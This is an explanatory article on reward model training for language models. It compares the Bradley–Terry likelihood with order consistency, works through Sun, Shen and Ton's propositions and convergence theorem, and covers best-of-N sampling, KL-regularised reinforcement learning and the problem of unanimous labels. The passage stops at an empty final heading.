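# Order consistency versus Bradley–Terry likelihood in reward model training

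## What does a reward model learn from comparisons, and how is it used?

A reward model is a function, usually a neural network, that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the reward. Developers of large language models use reward models because people cannot grade every answer the language model produces in training. Annotators judge a limited sample, normally by choosing between two responses, and the network learns to reproduce their judgements. It can then score as many new answers as needed. The standard way to turn the annotators' choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparison that began as a way to rate chess players in the 1920s.

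### From one comparison to a score

*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical training example. The prompt asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One response recommends a polite apology with an explanation and a new date; the other suggests saying you were busy and leaving the professor to deal with it. The annotator picks the first. The record holds the prompt, the two responses and the choice, but no grade for either response and no measure of how much better the first one is.

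The scorer is typically a language model with a different output stage. Prompt and response go in together, and, as *RRC* (2026) describes the design, a linear layer maps the network's last internal representation to one number. Training needs a rule that connects two of these numbers to a choice. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers response A to response B is

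P(A ≻ B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Here r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The logistic function σ is an S-shaped curve that equals one half at a difference of zero and approaches 1 as the difference grows. Training minimises the average, over all labelled pairs, of the Bradley–Terry loss, also known as the logistic pairwise loss:

loss = −log σ(r_preferred − r_other).

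This is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice, so minimising it amounts to maximum-likelihood estimation. Suppose three responses have rewards of 2, 1 and 0:

| Pair of rewards | Difference | Probability of preferring the higher | Loss if the annotator does | Loss if the annotator does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
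| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |

The third row follows from the first two. A reward difference of 1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1. Odds multiply along a chain of comparisons, so the odds that the highest-reward response is preferred to the lowest must be about 7.4 to 1, a probability of 0.88. The model also rules out cycles in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

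Ranking accuracy is a cruder measure of the result because it ignores the size of the gap between rewards. Annotation agreement is the share of labelled comparisons that a model orders as the annotator did, and ranking accuracy is that share on held-out data, meaning comparisons not used in training. Even a model with exactly the right rewards may not reach 100%. If annotators chose with the probabilities in the table, such a model would match 78% of their choices, averaged over the three pairs.

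Older applications of the Bradley–Terry model estimate one score for each contestant from many contests. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast this with reward modelling. In their example of a chatbot arena, where people vote between the answers of rival language models, 130 models had over 1.7 million comparisons between them, or more than 26,000 each. A response in a preference dataset typically appears in only one comparison, so N responses come with N/2 comparisons, but estimating N separate scores takes at least on the order of N log N. Reward modelling works only because the network computes every reward from the text, so training on a choice between two responses also changes the scores of similar responses. The scores that matter in use are those of new responses, which the network has to predict from their text.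 Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, accordingly treat reward models as a version of Bradley–Terry with covariates, in which measured features of the contestants determine their strength.

### Where the logistic curve comes from

One derivation assumes that the annotator judges imperfectly. In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone proposed that a person comparing two things perceives each with some error and picks whichever seems better at the time. An annotator comparing responses A and B therefore perceives r(A) plus one error and r(B) plus another, and chooses A if the first sum is larger. The probability of choosing A is the probability that B's error minus A's error is less than r(A) − r(B). The formula for this probability depends on how the errors are distributed.

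Suppose the noise terms added to r(A) and r(B) are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve that describes the largest of many random quantities. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows how to calculate the probability that A's perceived quality exceeds B's. Let a = e^(r(A)) and b = e^(r(B)). A's perceived quality is below x with probability exp(−a·e^(−x)), and B's is below x with probability exp(−b·e^(−x)). Multiplying the density of A's perceived quality at x by the probability that B's is below x, then integrating over all x, gives a / (a + b). Dividing top and bottom by a gives 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))), which is the Bradley–Terry formula.

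Thurstone assumed Gaussian errors, which replace σ with the cumulative normal curve. Hamilton and colleagues report a psychological interpretation of the two cases that Thompson and Singh gave in 1967. If a sensation is the average of many small stimuli, its distribution tends to the normal, and if it is the strongest of them, its distribution commonly tends to the Gumbel. The choice rarely matters much in practice because the fitted models are usually very similar. In the example above, a normal curve scaled to give 0.73 for neighbours gives 0.89 for the extremes, compared with 0.88 for σ.

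Sun and colleagues assume that each annotator is consistent but has a personal bias towards or against each response, so the randomness comes from which annotator is drawn. A single annotator whose judgments vary between occasions would produce the same formula, so the derivation does not show whether the error comes from differences between annotators or from inconsistency within one. The two interpretations have different implications when people differ systematically and no single order of the responses fits everyone.

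The formula depends only on differences between rewards, so adding the same constant to every reward has no effect. Rewards of 102, 101 and 100 give the same probabilities and loss as 2, 1 and 0, and no amount of comparison data can distinguish them. If annotators only compare responses to the same prompt, the constant can even differ from prompt to prompt. A reward of 3 therefore means nothing on its own. Statisticians fix the constant by convention, for instance by making the scores sum to zero, as Fang and colleagues note.

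Multiplying the rewards does change the probabilities. Doubling them to 4, 2 and 0 raises the probability for neighbours from 0.73 to 0.88 and for the extremes from 0.88 to 0.98. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, call the reward "scale-free" because preferences depend only on reward differences. But that reason shows only that adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, whereas multiplying the rewards changes the differences.

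### Two uses of the scores

Best-of-N sampling does not change the language model. Developers draw N responses to a prompt, score each one and keep the response with the highest reward. In *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025), a language model generated 16 candidates for each prompt, 20 reward models each scored all of them, and each reward model's top choice went forward to the final evaluation. Only which response ranks first matters, so a monotone transformation, meaning any change of scores that keeps their order, has no effect. For example, rewards of 2, 1 and 0 select the same response as rewards of 50, 1 and 0.

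KL-regularised reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. The model under training, called the policy and written π, generates responses; the reward model scores them; and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model π_ref, usually the same language model as it stood before reinforcement learning. The policy should maximise

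E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x)).

The expectation is over prompts x and responses y from the policy, and the penalty is also averaged over prompts. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the policy's own responses, of the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities that π and π_ref give to a response. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they become more different. The positive number β controls how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π_ref. Without the penalty, the policy could drift towards odd responses that the reward model overrates, or produce only a few different responses.

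Adding a constant to all rewards also doesn't change which policy is best here, because it raises the objective equally for every policy. Stretching the differences between rewards can change it, because the objective weighs reward against divergence. With β at 0.1, a gain of one unit of reward offsets up to ten units of divergence. If the rewards double, the same improvement offsets up to twenty.

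A reward model can also do well in best-of-N but lag in PPO for reasons unrelated to scale. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), this happened with reward models that started from a different base model than the policy or learned from unfamiliar prompts.

Sun and colleagues argue that training needs to recover only the order of rewards, not the differences between them. A reward model exists to pick out good responses, so in their view any monotone transformation of the true reward, the unobserved score behind the annotators' choices, is enough. The Bradley–Terry loss is then one of several sufficient objectives, though it also fits the differences between rewards. For example, the scores 2, 1, 0 and the scores 20, 10, 0 have identical ranking accuracy on any dataset. But if annotators prefer the higher-scored of two neighbouring responses with probability 0.73, the average loss on such a pair is 0.58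 under the first set and 2.69 under the second. The dispute is over whether information about the size of these differences is useful when the reward model is applied.

### Origins

Ernst Zermelo published the model at the end of the 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry independently rediscovered it in 1952. In 1959 R. Duncan Luce derived it from an axiom about choice, which is why some authors call it the Bradley–Terry–Luce model. The Elo system for rating chess players uses a closely related model.

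In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues brought the Bradley–Terry model into deep reinforcement learning. Contractors watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game and picked the better clip in each pair. The researchers used a logistic loss to fit these choices, training a network to assign a reward to each moment and summing the rewards over each clip. Meanwhile, they trained a second network to earn that reward. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to make a comparison, and between 30 minutes and five hours to complete all the comparisons for a task.

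In that work, Christiano and colleagues made two adjustments related to the scale of the rewards. They assumed a 10% chance that the human answers at random, because people keep making mistakes however large the difference in reward. This assumption caps the predicted probability of any choice at 0.95. They also normalised the rewards to a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, because the comparisons don't determine where the rewards are centred. That reason only justifies setting the mean, but fixing the standard deviation also overwrites the overall scale fitted by maximising the likelihood.

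In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues used the method to train InstructGPT, a language model. Their sequence of supervised fine-tuning, reward model training and reinforcement learning became standard.

### Verifiers and generative judges

Developers now use other kinds of reward alongside reward models that output only a number. When a task has a checkable answer, they can use a verifiable reward, where a program tests whether a mathematical result matches the expected answer or code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) recommends making tasks verifiable wherever possible. A program takes little compute, returns the same score every time, and is harder for a policy to exploit than a learned approximation. Open-ended helpfulness mostly can't be checked this way, so developers still use learned rewards for it. Rubrics extend this kind of checking to some open-ended tasks. As *A Cheap Verifier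 is Good Enough* (2026) describes them, they split quality into explicit criteria, a language model judges each one, and a formula combines the judgments into a single reward, which depends strongly on the model doing the judging.

Generative reward models write their verdict as text instead of outputting a number directly. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reports in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) that it dropped scalar reward models for tasks that are hard to verify. The language model being trained also acts as the judge, with rubric-guided data, and reinforcement learning improves its answers and its judging together. DeepSeek claims that this method gives robust scores with only a small set of human annotations.

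Generative reward models do not consistently outperform scalar ones on benchmarks. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026), Skywork-Reward-8B, a scalar model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, orders 76.5% of pairs correctly on average. The generative DeepSeek-GRM-16B, with twice the parameters and far more training data, scores 65.2%. DeepSeek-V3.2, a general-purpose model with 671 billion parameters, reaches 86.4% when used as a judge. *Reason Only When Needed* (2026) averages best-of-N and pairwise tests and finds almost no gap between an 8-billion-parameter Skywork scalar model, at 0.693, and the generative DeepSeek-GRM-27B, at 0.690. The judge's size seems to matter at least as much as the form of its output, and a small scalar model can still score many responses with little compute.

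Some generative systems also still use the Bradley–Terry model. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) uses verifiers where possible and otherwise has a generative judge compare each response with a fixed reference response. It keeps a log-sigmoid loss on preference pairs, much like the one for scalar models, and converts the judge's score into a Bradley–Terry win rate, which it uses as the reward. The conversion keeps the order of the scores, but because a win rate cannot exceed 1, it compresses the differences among responses that beat the reference easily.

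## Why might the correct order be enough?

Sun and colleagues base their argument on best-of-N sampling, where any strictly increasing transformation of the true reward selects the same response. Minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss requires more than the correct order. If nothing limits the model, σ(r(A) − r(B)) must equal the proportion of annotators who would choose A over B for every pair, but best-of-N sampling doesn't use those proportions.

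In an informal account of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton use sport to explain why the correct order might be enough. People who bet on matches need accurate scores to work out each team's probability of winning, but someone choosing among several answers to one prompt only needs to find the best one.

A classifier is calibrated if about 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% probability are correct. Many neural classifiers are overconfident, but people still use them because the label they rank first is usually right. Overconfidence can be just as harmless in a reward model. If annotators prefer the better of two responses 73% of the time and the model predicts 99%, best-of-N still keeps the better response. Sun and colleagues call calibration a potentially harder problem than accuracy, and say that it almost requires a cross-entropy loss such as the Bradley–Terry loss. A developer who needs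 only the order has more losses to choose from, and could even train an ordinary classifier on single responses.

The idea that the correct order might be enough is older than language models. In *Ranking and empirical minimization of U-statistics*, Clémençon, Lugosi and Vayatis (2006) studied ranking for applications such as document retrieval and credit scoring, where the aim is to put the better of two items first. They point out that any strictly increasing transformation of an optimal scoring function is also optimal. Their ranking rules use only the order of the labels.

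Best-of-N only requires the model to rank the best response first, so the correct order is sufficient but not necessary. Sixteen candidates form 120 pairs. A model that completely reversed the worst ten responses would get 45 pairs wrong and still pick the best response, while a model that only swapped the top two would get 119 pairs right and pick the second best. The share of correctly ordered pairs is therefore only a rough guide to how often a model picks the best response.

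### The condition, the noise and the objective

Sun and colleagues turn the argument into a condition on pairs. Write r for the true reward and r̂ for the learned one. For any two distinct prompt-response pairs, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂), they require

(r̂(x₁, y₁) − r̂(x₂, y₂)) · (r(x₁, y₁) − r(x₂, y₂)) > 0.

The product is positive only when both differences have the same sign, so the learned reward must be higher for the response with the higher true reward. If this holds for every pair, the learned reward is a strictly increasing function of the true reward. The condition cannot hold for ties, because the product is zero when two responses have equal true rewards.

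In the ICLR version of *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) claim that the correct order is enough for sampling-based optimisation, such as best-of-N, and for contextual bandits. In a contextual bandit, an algorithm sees a situation, takes one action and receives a reward. Order is enough there if the algorithm takes the action with the highest expected reward, but not if it must weigh reward against something else, as KL-regularised reinforcement learning does.

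Nobody observes the true reward, so training relies on annotators who make mistakes. Sun and colleagues assume that annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality. Specifically, an annotator picks the better response with probability ξ(Δr), where Δr is the absolute difference between the two true rewards and ξ is an increasing function with values between one half and 1. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case ξ(Δr) = σ(Δr), and Thurstone's model with Gaussian errors is another. The assumption is weaker than either model because it doesn't require a particular ξ.

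The objective is the probability that the model orders a pair as the annotator did:

E[ 1{h = Ĥ} ].

Here h is the annotator's choice, Ĥ is the model's, and the indicator 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise. This quantity is an agreement rate, so training should maximise it, although Sun and colleagues call it a loss and write of minimising it. They also use "order consistency" both for agreement with the annotators (annotation agreement), which a developer can measure, and for agreement with the true reward (order consistency proper), which a developer wants but cannot measure. The argument depends on inferring the second from the first.

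### Testing the proposition

Sun and colleagues try to make this connection in Proposition 9 of the long version, which is Proposition 3.3 in the ICLR version. They suppose that the model disagrees with the annotators on at most a share δε of pairs, where δ is between 0 and 1 and ε is below 3/20. By Markov's inequality, the rate of disagreement can then reach ε on at most a share δ of pairs, when pairs are grouped by reward gap. At the remaining gaps, the proposition guarantees that the model orders at least

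(1 − ε) · ξ² + ε · (1 − ξ)²

of pairs correctly. The last step requires annotators who are nearly always right. Let κ be the share of pairs on which ξ is below √(ε² + 1 − 3ε) + ε, a threshold of about 0.94 when ε is 0.11. The model then orders at least

1 − 4ε − κ − δ

of all pairs as the true reward does.

The proof multiplies by the annotators' accuracy ξ twice instead of once, but the bound still holds. Where the model disagrees with the annotators on less than a fraction ε of pairs, it must be right on at least ξ − ε of them. This fraction exceeds the published expression by (1 − ξ)(ξ − 2ε), which cannot be negative when ξ is at least one half and ε is below 3/20.

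The premise is a more serious problem, because even a model with the true order disagrees with every label that an annotator got wrong. A model with the wrong order on some pair does no better there, since annotators are right at least half the time. So no model can be expected to disagree with fresh labels less often than annotators err. Clémençon and colleagues prove more generally that the lowest possible error is the average probability of the less likely outcome. A large network can still memorise its training labels, including the mistakes, but this does not affect the argument because the proposition concerns expected agreement over the whole population of comparisons.

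So δε must be at least as large as the annotators' error rate, which we can call e. The most favourable choice sets δ equal to 4ε, and with κ at zero the guarantee becomes

1 − 4√e.

At 5% annotator error, the proposition guarantees only that the model orders at least about 11% of pairs correctly, while random guessing would get 50%. The guarantee exceeds 50% only if annotators err on fewer than about 1.6% of pairs, and it falls to zero at 6.25%.

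Sun and colleagues' own annotators are much noisier than that. In their simulations, annotators mislabel 5% to 38% of pairs, a range they consider realistic for people. In a worked example where the rewards of two responses follow a normal distribution, they report that annotators label 67.5% of pairs correctly, though their density formula gives about 72.5% for the settings they state. With either figure, no model can satisfy the premise, because δε has to stay below 15%.

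### Two arguments that do work

A model can misorder a pair only if the annotator was wrong or the model disagreed with the annotator. If the annotator was right and the model agreed, the model was right too. This gives the union bound:

order error ≤ annotator error + disagreement with annotators.

The union bound holds without any assumption about ξ and is much stronger than the proposition. The table assumes the best possible model, which disagrees with annotators exactly as often as they are wrong.

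| Annotator error | Correct pairs guaranteed by Proposition 9, at most | Correct pairs guaranteed by the union bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60% | 98% |
| 5% | 11% | 90% |
| 10% | none | 80% |
| 32.5% | none | 35% |

The last row shows that the union bound also fails at realistic levels of noise. The bound adds the annotators' errors to the model's disagreements with them, since the two could fall on different pairs. For a model with the true order, they fall on exactly the same pairs, because the model disagrees only where the annotator was wrong.

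A second argument takes this overlap into account. Consider a single pair that annotators label correctly with probability ξ. If the model orders it correctly, it disagrees with a fresh label with probability 1 − ξ. If the model orders it wrongly, it disagrees with probability ξ. The wrong order therefore adds 2ξ − 1 to the expected disagreement. Averaging over all pairs gives the excess-error identity:

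disagreement − lowest possible disagreement = E[ (2ξ − 1) · 1{wrong order} ].

Clémençon and colleagues derive an identity of the same form for items labelled good or bad. It weights each misordered pair by the difference between the two items' probabilities of being good.

If ξ is above one half on every pair, each misordered pair adds a positive amount to the right-hand side. A model with the highest possible agreement must therefore put all pairs in their true order, except possibly for a set of pairs with probability zero. This holds even if annotators get a third of all pairs wrong. Sun and colleagues are therefore right that maximising agreement with noisy annotators also recovers the order of the true reward, although their proposition does not prove this.

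The identity also applies to models that don't quite reach the minimum disagreement. Suppose a model's disagreement is 2 percentage points above the minimum. On pairs that annotators label correctly at least 75% of the time, each mistake has a weight of at least 0.5, so the misordered pairs of this kind make up at most 0.02 / 0.5 = 4% of all pairs. For pairs that annotators label correctly at least 90% of the time, the limit is 2.5%.

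The same 2-point shortfall allows more ordering errors on close pairs, where annotators are right only slightly more than half the time. If annotators were right 55% of the time on every pair, the shortfall could mean the wrong order on 20% of pairs. With normally distributed rewards and 67.5% correct labels, it could mean the wrong order on up to about a quarter of all pairs, but only if annotators were right less than 58% of the time on each of those pairs. Under Sun and colleagues' noise assumption, these pairs have the smallest difference in true reward, so choosing the wrong response loses little reward.

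For the identity to be useful, it is enough that most annotators would choose the truly better response on each pair, even if ξ doesn't increase with the reward gap. This weaker requirement fails if most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant correct one, because ξ is then below one half on that pair and 2ξ − 1 is negative. Maximising agreement then teaches the model the annotators' mistake, and more labels of the same kind only make this outcome more certain. Sun and colleagues rule this case out by assuming that ξ never falls below one half. There may also be no single order that suits people who want different things.

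A developer also can't tell from ranking accuracy alone how far a model is from the minimum. An accuracy of 65% is nearly perfect if annotators are right 67.5% of the time and poor if they are right 90% of the time. The developer therefore needs to estimate the annotators' error rate, for instance by having several people label the same pairs.

Limited data adds a separate source of error. Clémençon and colleagues show that the rule that makes the fewest mistakes on n examples has an expected excess error that shrinks roughly in proportion to √(V/n), where V measures how flexible the class of rules is. They compare every example with every other, but the bound also holds if each example appears in only one comparison, as a response in a preference dataset typically does. For a neural network with billions of weights, V is so large that the bound is numerically useless, but it still shows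 that sparse comparisons are enough in principle.

### Why training uses a smooth loss

Even if agreement is the goal, it is hard to maximise directly because it counts each pair as either right or wrong. A small change to the network's weights usually moves every score slightly without changing the order of any pair, so agreement stays the same and gives gradient descent no direction to follow. When two scores cross, agreement jumps. *Mind the Gap* (Mohri and Zhong, 2026) describes direct optimisation of this ranking error as intractable, which is why practical methods minimise a convex surrogate, a smoother loss that stands in for the count of mistakes. The Bradley–Terry loss is one such surrogate. It changes whenever a score changes, and it falls as the preferred response moves further ahead.

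The substitution is safe only if a low surrogate loss implies few mistakes. *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds* (Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe, 2006) gives general upper bounds on excess classification error in terms of excess surrogate loss. If annotators label a pair correctly 75% of the time, the expected Bradley–Terry loss on that pair is lowest when the model gives the better response a 75% chance of being preferred. A model with the wrong order gives it less than 50%, and its expected loss is at least 0.13 higher. If the average loss is within 0.005 of the theoretical minimum, mistakes on pairs at least this clear can therefore make up at most about 4% of all pairs. On a pair that annotators label correctly 55% of the time, the wrong order may raise the expected loss by as little as 0.005, so a low average loss does much less to limit mistakes on close pairs.

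Mohri and Zhong prove a more pessimistic result. For some classes of scoring functions, no general bound can guarantee few mistakes from a nearly minimal surrogate loss. In these classes, for any positive number, however small, there is a pair of responses whose scores no function in the class can separate by more than that number. Their example is near-synonyms. Suppose all the data consist of one such pair, and annotators always prefer the same response. A function that scores everything zero has almost the lowest surrogate loss in the class, because no other function can separate the two responses by much. But it gets every comparison wrong, since Mohri and Zhong count a tie as a mistake here. Their remedy is to require a margin between the two scores.

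The theorem describes a worst case, in which the data consist entirely of a pair that the model can barely distinguish. The function that misorders this pair is only close to the minimum, and a function that reached the minimum would order it correctly. The theorem also assumes a limit on how far the network can stretch its scores. Without that limit, the network could separate any two responses with different scores by multiplying all its scores by a large enough number. Networks trained for a finite time have such a limit in practice, so the result applies to them, but mainly for near-identical responses, where the wrong choice often matters least.

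Even exactly minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss can put responses in the wrong order if annotators do not behave as the model assumes. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with three responses, A, B and C. Suppose, for instance, that 55% of annotators prefer A to B, 55% prefer A to C and 73% prefer B to C. The majority choices give the order A, B, C. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model with equal weight on each pair gives rewards of about 0.52 for A, 0.63 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because its clear win over C raises its reward by more than its narrow loss to A lowers it.

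The order A, B, C agrees with 61% of annotations, while the fitted order agrees with about 58%. Maximising agreement would have recovered the majority order, because the majority is right on every pair. The noise assumption fails in this example because accuracy does not rise with the reward gap. The gap between A and C must be larger than the gap between B and C, yet annotators are less accurate on A against C. The excess-error identity still holds. Agreement and the Bradley–Terry loss are different objectives once annotators depart from the model, even with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible network.

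### Order within a prompt and across prompts

Sun and colleagues' condition covers any two prompt-response pairs, including responses to different prompts. This is stronger than necessary for best-of-N, the use that motivates the condition, because best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt.

Suppose the two responses to one prompt have true rewards of 5 and 4, and the two responses to another have true rewards of 1 and 0. A model that scores the first prompt's responses 1 and 0 and the second's 5 and 4 picks the better response to each prompt, but orders only two of the six pairs correctly because it gets all four cross-prompt comparisons wrong. A model that scores the first prompt's responses 4 and 5 and the second's 0 and 1 picks the worse response to each prompt, but orders four of the six pairs correctly. Ranking accuracy on a mixture of same-prompt and cross-prompt pairs can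 therefore favour the model that is worse for best-of-N.

Same-prompt comparisons do not directly determine the order of responses across prompts, because adding a different constant to each prompt's rewards leaves every comparison unchanged. Sun and colleagues compare this with young footballers who play only in their own city. Local matches rank the players within each city, but comparing players from different cities requires matches between cities. A network may still learn something about the order across prompts, because it applies the same weights to every prompt and response, but the labels provide no test of whether that order is correct.

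Sun and colleagues therefore propose asking annotators to compare responses to different prompts. They show that, under certain conditions, annotators should make fewer mistakes on these comparisons, because larger gaps in reward are easier to judge. If rewards are normally distributed around a separate average for each prompt, two responses to different prompts are on average at least as far apart in reward as two responses to the same prompt. For example, if the averages vary as much between prompts as the responses do within one, the expected gap rises from about 1.13 to 1.60 within-prompt standard deviations. The result extends to other symmetric, single-peaked distributions, provided that each further increase in the gap adds less to the annotators' accuracy.

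But some of that accuracy comes from differences between the prompts. If one prompt is easy and the other hard, almost any response to the easy one may look more helpful, so the label contains little information about which of several responses to the same prompt is best. Cross-prompt labels help best-of-N to the extent that the network learns general features of good responses from them. Sun and colleagues' simulations suggest that it does, and that the gains are largest when the two responses to each prompt are very similar. A same-prompt label is then nearly random, so even an indirect comparison can be more informative.

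KL-regularised reinforcement learning doesn't need the order across prompts either, at least for finding its best policy, because the policy can't choose which prompts it receives. That order does matter when a developer scores a whole dataset and keeps the highest-scoring answers for further training. With the wrong constants, the developer would keep mediocre answers to some prompts and discard excellent answers to others.

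## What does the Bradley–Terry likelihood recover beyond the order?

Minimising the Bradley–Terry loss also produces an estimate of how far apart two responses are. The information comes from contrary choices. If a share p of annotators prefer response A to response B, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability is also p, which means that

r(A) − r(B) = log(p / (1 − p)).

A 90/10 split gives a reward gap of 2.20, and a 99/1 split gives 4.60. The estimate depends entirely on the size of the minority and is very sensitive when the minority is small. Going from 50% to 60% agreement adds 0.41 to the gap, while going from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31.

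### Predictability or strength of preference?

More careful annotators make the fitted reward gaps larger, even if the responses stay the same. Sun and colleagues simulated annotators who pick the better response with probability σ(c·Δr), where Δr is the gap in true reward and c, which they varied from 0.5 to 10, measures how careful the annotators are. With unlimited labels, a Bradley–Terry fit would return c times the true gap, so two responses one unit apart would be 0.5 apart with the least careful annotators and 10 apart with the most careful.

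The gap between two fitted rewards is the difference in quality divided by the typical size of the annotators' errors, and comparisons alone cannot separate the quality difference from the error size. Sun and colleagues fix the unit of reward by assuming the errors follow a standard logistic distribution. Their conclusion that the fitted reward converges to the real one, up to an additive constant, holds in that unit.

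The gaps have an unknown unit, and their ratios aren't meaningful either, because annotators make more errors on pairs whose differences are harder to see. Suppose two answers are identical except for a spelling mistake, and 99% of annotators choose the clean one, although none of them cares much. Suppose also that two medical answers differ in a dangerous dose that few people notice, and annotators split 55/45. The fitted gap is 4.60 for the spelling mistake and 0.20 for the dose.

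The scale therefore measures how predictable a choice is. It measures strength of preference only to the extent that people choose more consistently when their preference is stronger. That is plausible on average, but the labels aren't enough to confirm it for a particular pair. Graded ratings, where annotators say how much better a response is, measure strength of preference more directly.

### The convergence theorem

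Sun and colleagues prove that a neural reward model can recover the choice probabilities even when each response appears in only one comparison. In their setting, a fixed embedding turns each prompt-response pair into d numbers between 0 and 1, and the true reward is an unknown function of those numbers. A simple feed-forward network (a multilayer perceptron) learns this function from n comparisons by minimising the Bradley–Terry loss.

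They measure the error by the truncated KL risk. If p is the true probability that annotators prefer the first response and p̂ is the model's estimate, the risk is

E[ p · min(B, log(p/p̂)) + (1 − p) · min(B, log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))) ].

Without the cap B, this is the average KL divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. A pair for which the model predicts 99% when the true probability is 90% contributes 0.14. The cap prevents a single pair from making the average infinite, which would happen if the model gave zero probability to a choice that annotators sometimes make.

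The theorem needs two main assumptions about the true reward and the comparisons:

- Smoothness. Similar embeddings must have similar rewards. A number s describes how smooth the reward function is, roughly by how many times one can differentiate it and still get bounded results.
- Few near-certain choices. The share of comparisons in which one of the two choices has probability t or less must be at most a constant times t^α, with α between 0 and 1. A higher α allows fewer lopsided comparisons.

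The network must also have bounded weights, most of them zero, and training must come close to the lowest possible loss. For large enough n, the risk is then at most

C′ · B · L · φ · log²(n),

where C′ is an unspecified constant, L is the number of layers, and φ shrinks in proportion to n^(−(1+α)s / ((1+α)s + d)).

The bound tends to zero, but d is in the denominator of the exponent, and embeddings have many dimensions. With s = 2, α = 1 and 2,000 dimensions, the exponent is −4/2004, or about −0.002. Increasing n from one comparison to 40,000, the largest number in Sun and colleagues' experiments, reduces φ by only about 2%. Halving it would take around 10^151 comparisons. Because log²(n) grows and the theorem requires L to grow at least in proportion to log(n), the bound as a whole rises with more data until n exceeds 10^600. At 40,000 comparisons, φ · log²(n) is about 1,750. Since the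 risk can never exceed B, the bound is uninformative at that sample size unless C′ is tiny.

The proof uses the fact that the same network scores both responses to get a rate that depends on d rather than on the 2d numbers that describe a pair, but this makes little difference at this size. Real reward models learn from tens of thousands of comparisons, so the reward is presumably much simpler than the smoothness assumption requires. If the reward depended on only ten known features, the same formula would shrink φ by about 95%. The theorem shows that the method works in the limit, but not why it works with the datasets people have.

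A corollary converts errors in probability into errors in the reward gap by dividing by p̃(1 − p̃), where p̃ lies between the true and the predicted probability. The same error in probability therefore produces a larger error in the gap when the choice is nearly certain. The table shows this for a single pair. Its last column gives the number of independent labels needed to estimate the gap with a standard error of about 0.2.

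| Share preferring the better response | Gap | Change in gap if the share is half a point higher | Labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 0.03 | 133 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 0.06 | 278 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 0.70 | 2,525 |

Sun and colleagues conclude that annotators should compare responses that are relatively close in reward. This is in tension with their case for comparisons across prompts, which rests on larger gaps being easier to judge. Both recommendations make sense for different purposes, since easy comparisons give a more reliable order and close ones give a more precise estimate of the difference in reward.

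### Labels that never conflict

If every annotator prefers A to B, no finite gap between the two responses' scores minimizes the loss on that pair. The loss is 0.0067 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10, and it keeps falling as the gap grows. Fang and colleagues give the general condition for a finite solution, which Ford proved in 1957. When every response has its own score, the likelihood has a finite and unique maximum only if, for every way of dividing the responses into two groups, each group contains a response that has beaten one in the other group.

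Preference datasets fail this condition almost everywhere, because the losing response in a typical pair appears in no other comparison. This can happen even when the true preference probabilities are well short of certainty. A single label is always unanimous, and if annotators prefer A to B 90% of the time, ten labels on the pair will all agree 35% of the time.

A neural network can still have a finite optimum, because it uses the same weights for all pairs and similar pairs may have conflicting labels. But if the network is flexible enough to order every training pair as the annotators did, each doubling of its final linear layer's weights doubles every reward gap and lowers the loss, so there is no finite optimum.

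When every label for a pair favors the same response, training in practice stops while the reward gap is still finite, so the size of the gap depends on when training stops. If gradient descent adjusted the gap directly, with a learning rate of 1, the gap would reach about 4.6 after 100 steps and 6.9 after 1,000. A developer who read these gaps as preferences would infer a 99/1 split from the shorter run and a 99.9/0.1 split from the longer one, even though the labels were identical.

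Fang and colleagues mention ridge regularisation, a penalty on the squared rewards, as a way to guarantee a single finite solution. The strength of the penalty then helps set the scale of the rewards. For one pair with one label, adding 0.05 times the sum of the squared rewards to the loss gives a gap of 2.1 between the two rewards. Reducing that factor to 0.005 widens the gap to 3.9.

Sun and colleagues report that Azar and colleagues raised the problem of unanimous labels in 2023 for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the same logistic loss, with an implicit reward of λ · log(π/π_ref), where λ sets the strength of the KL penalty. Since no probability can exceed 1, the reward gap between the preferred and rejected responses can grow without limit only if the policy's probability for the rejected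 response goes to zero. A larger λ slows this but doesn't stop it, so the penalty fails to keep the policy near the reference model.

### Comparisons that do not connect

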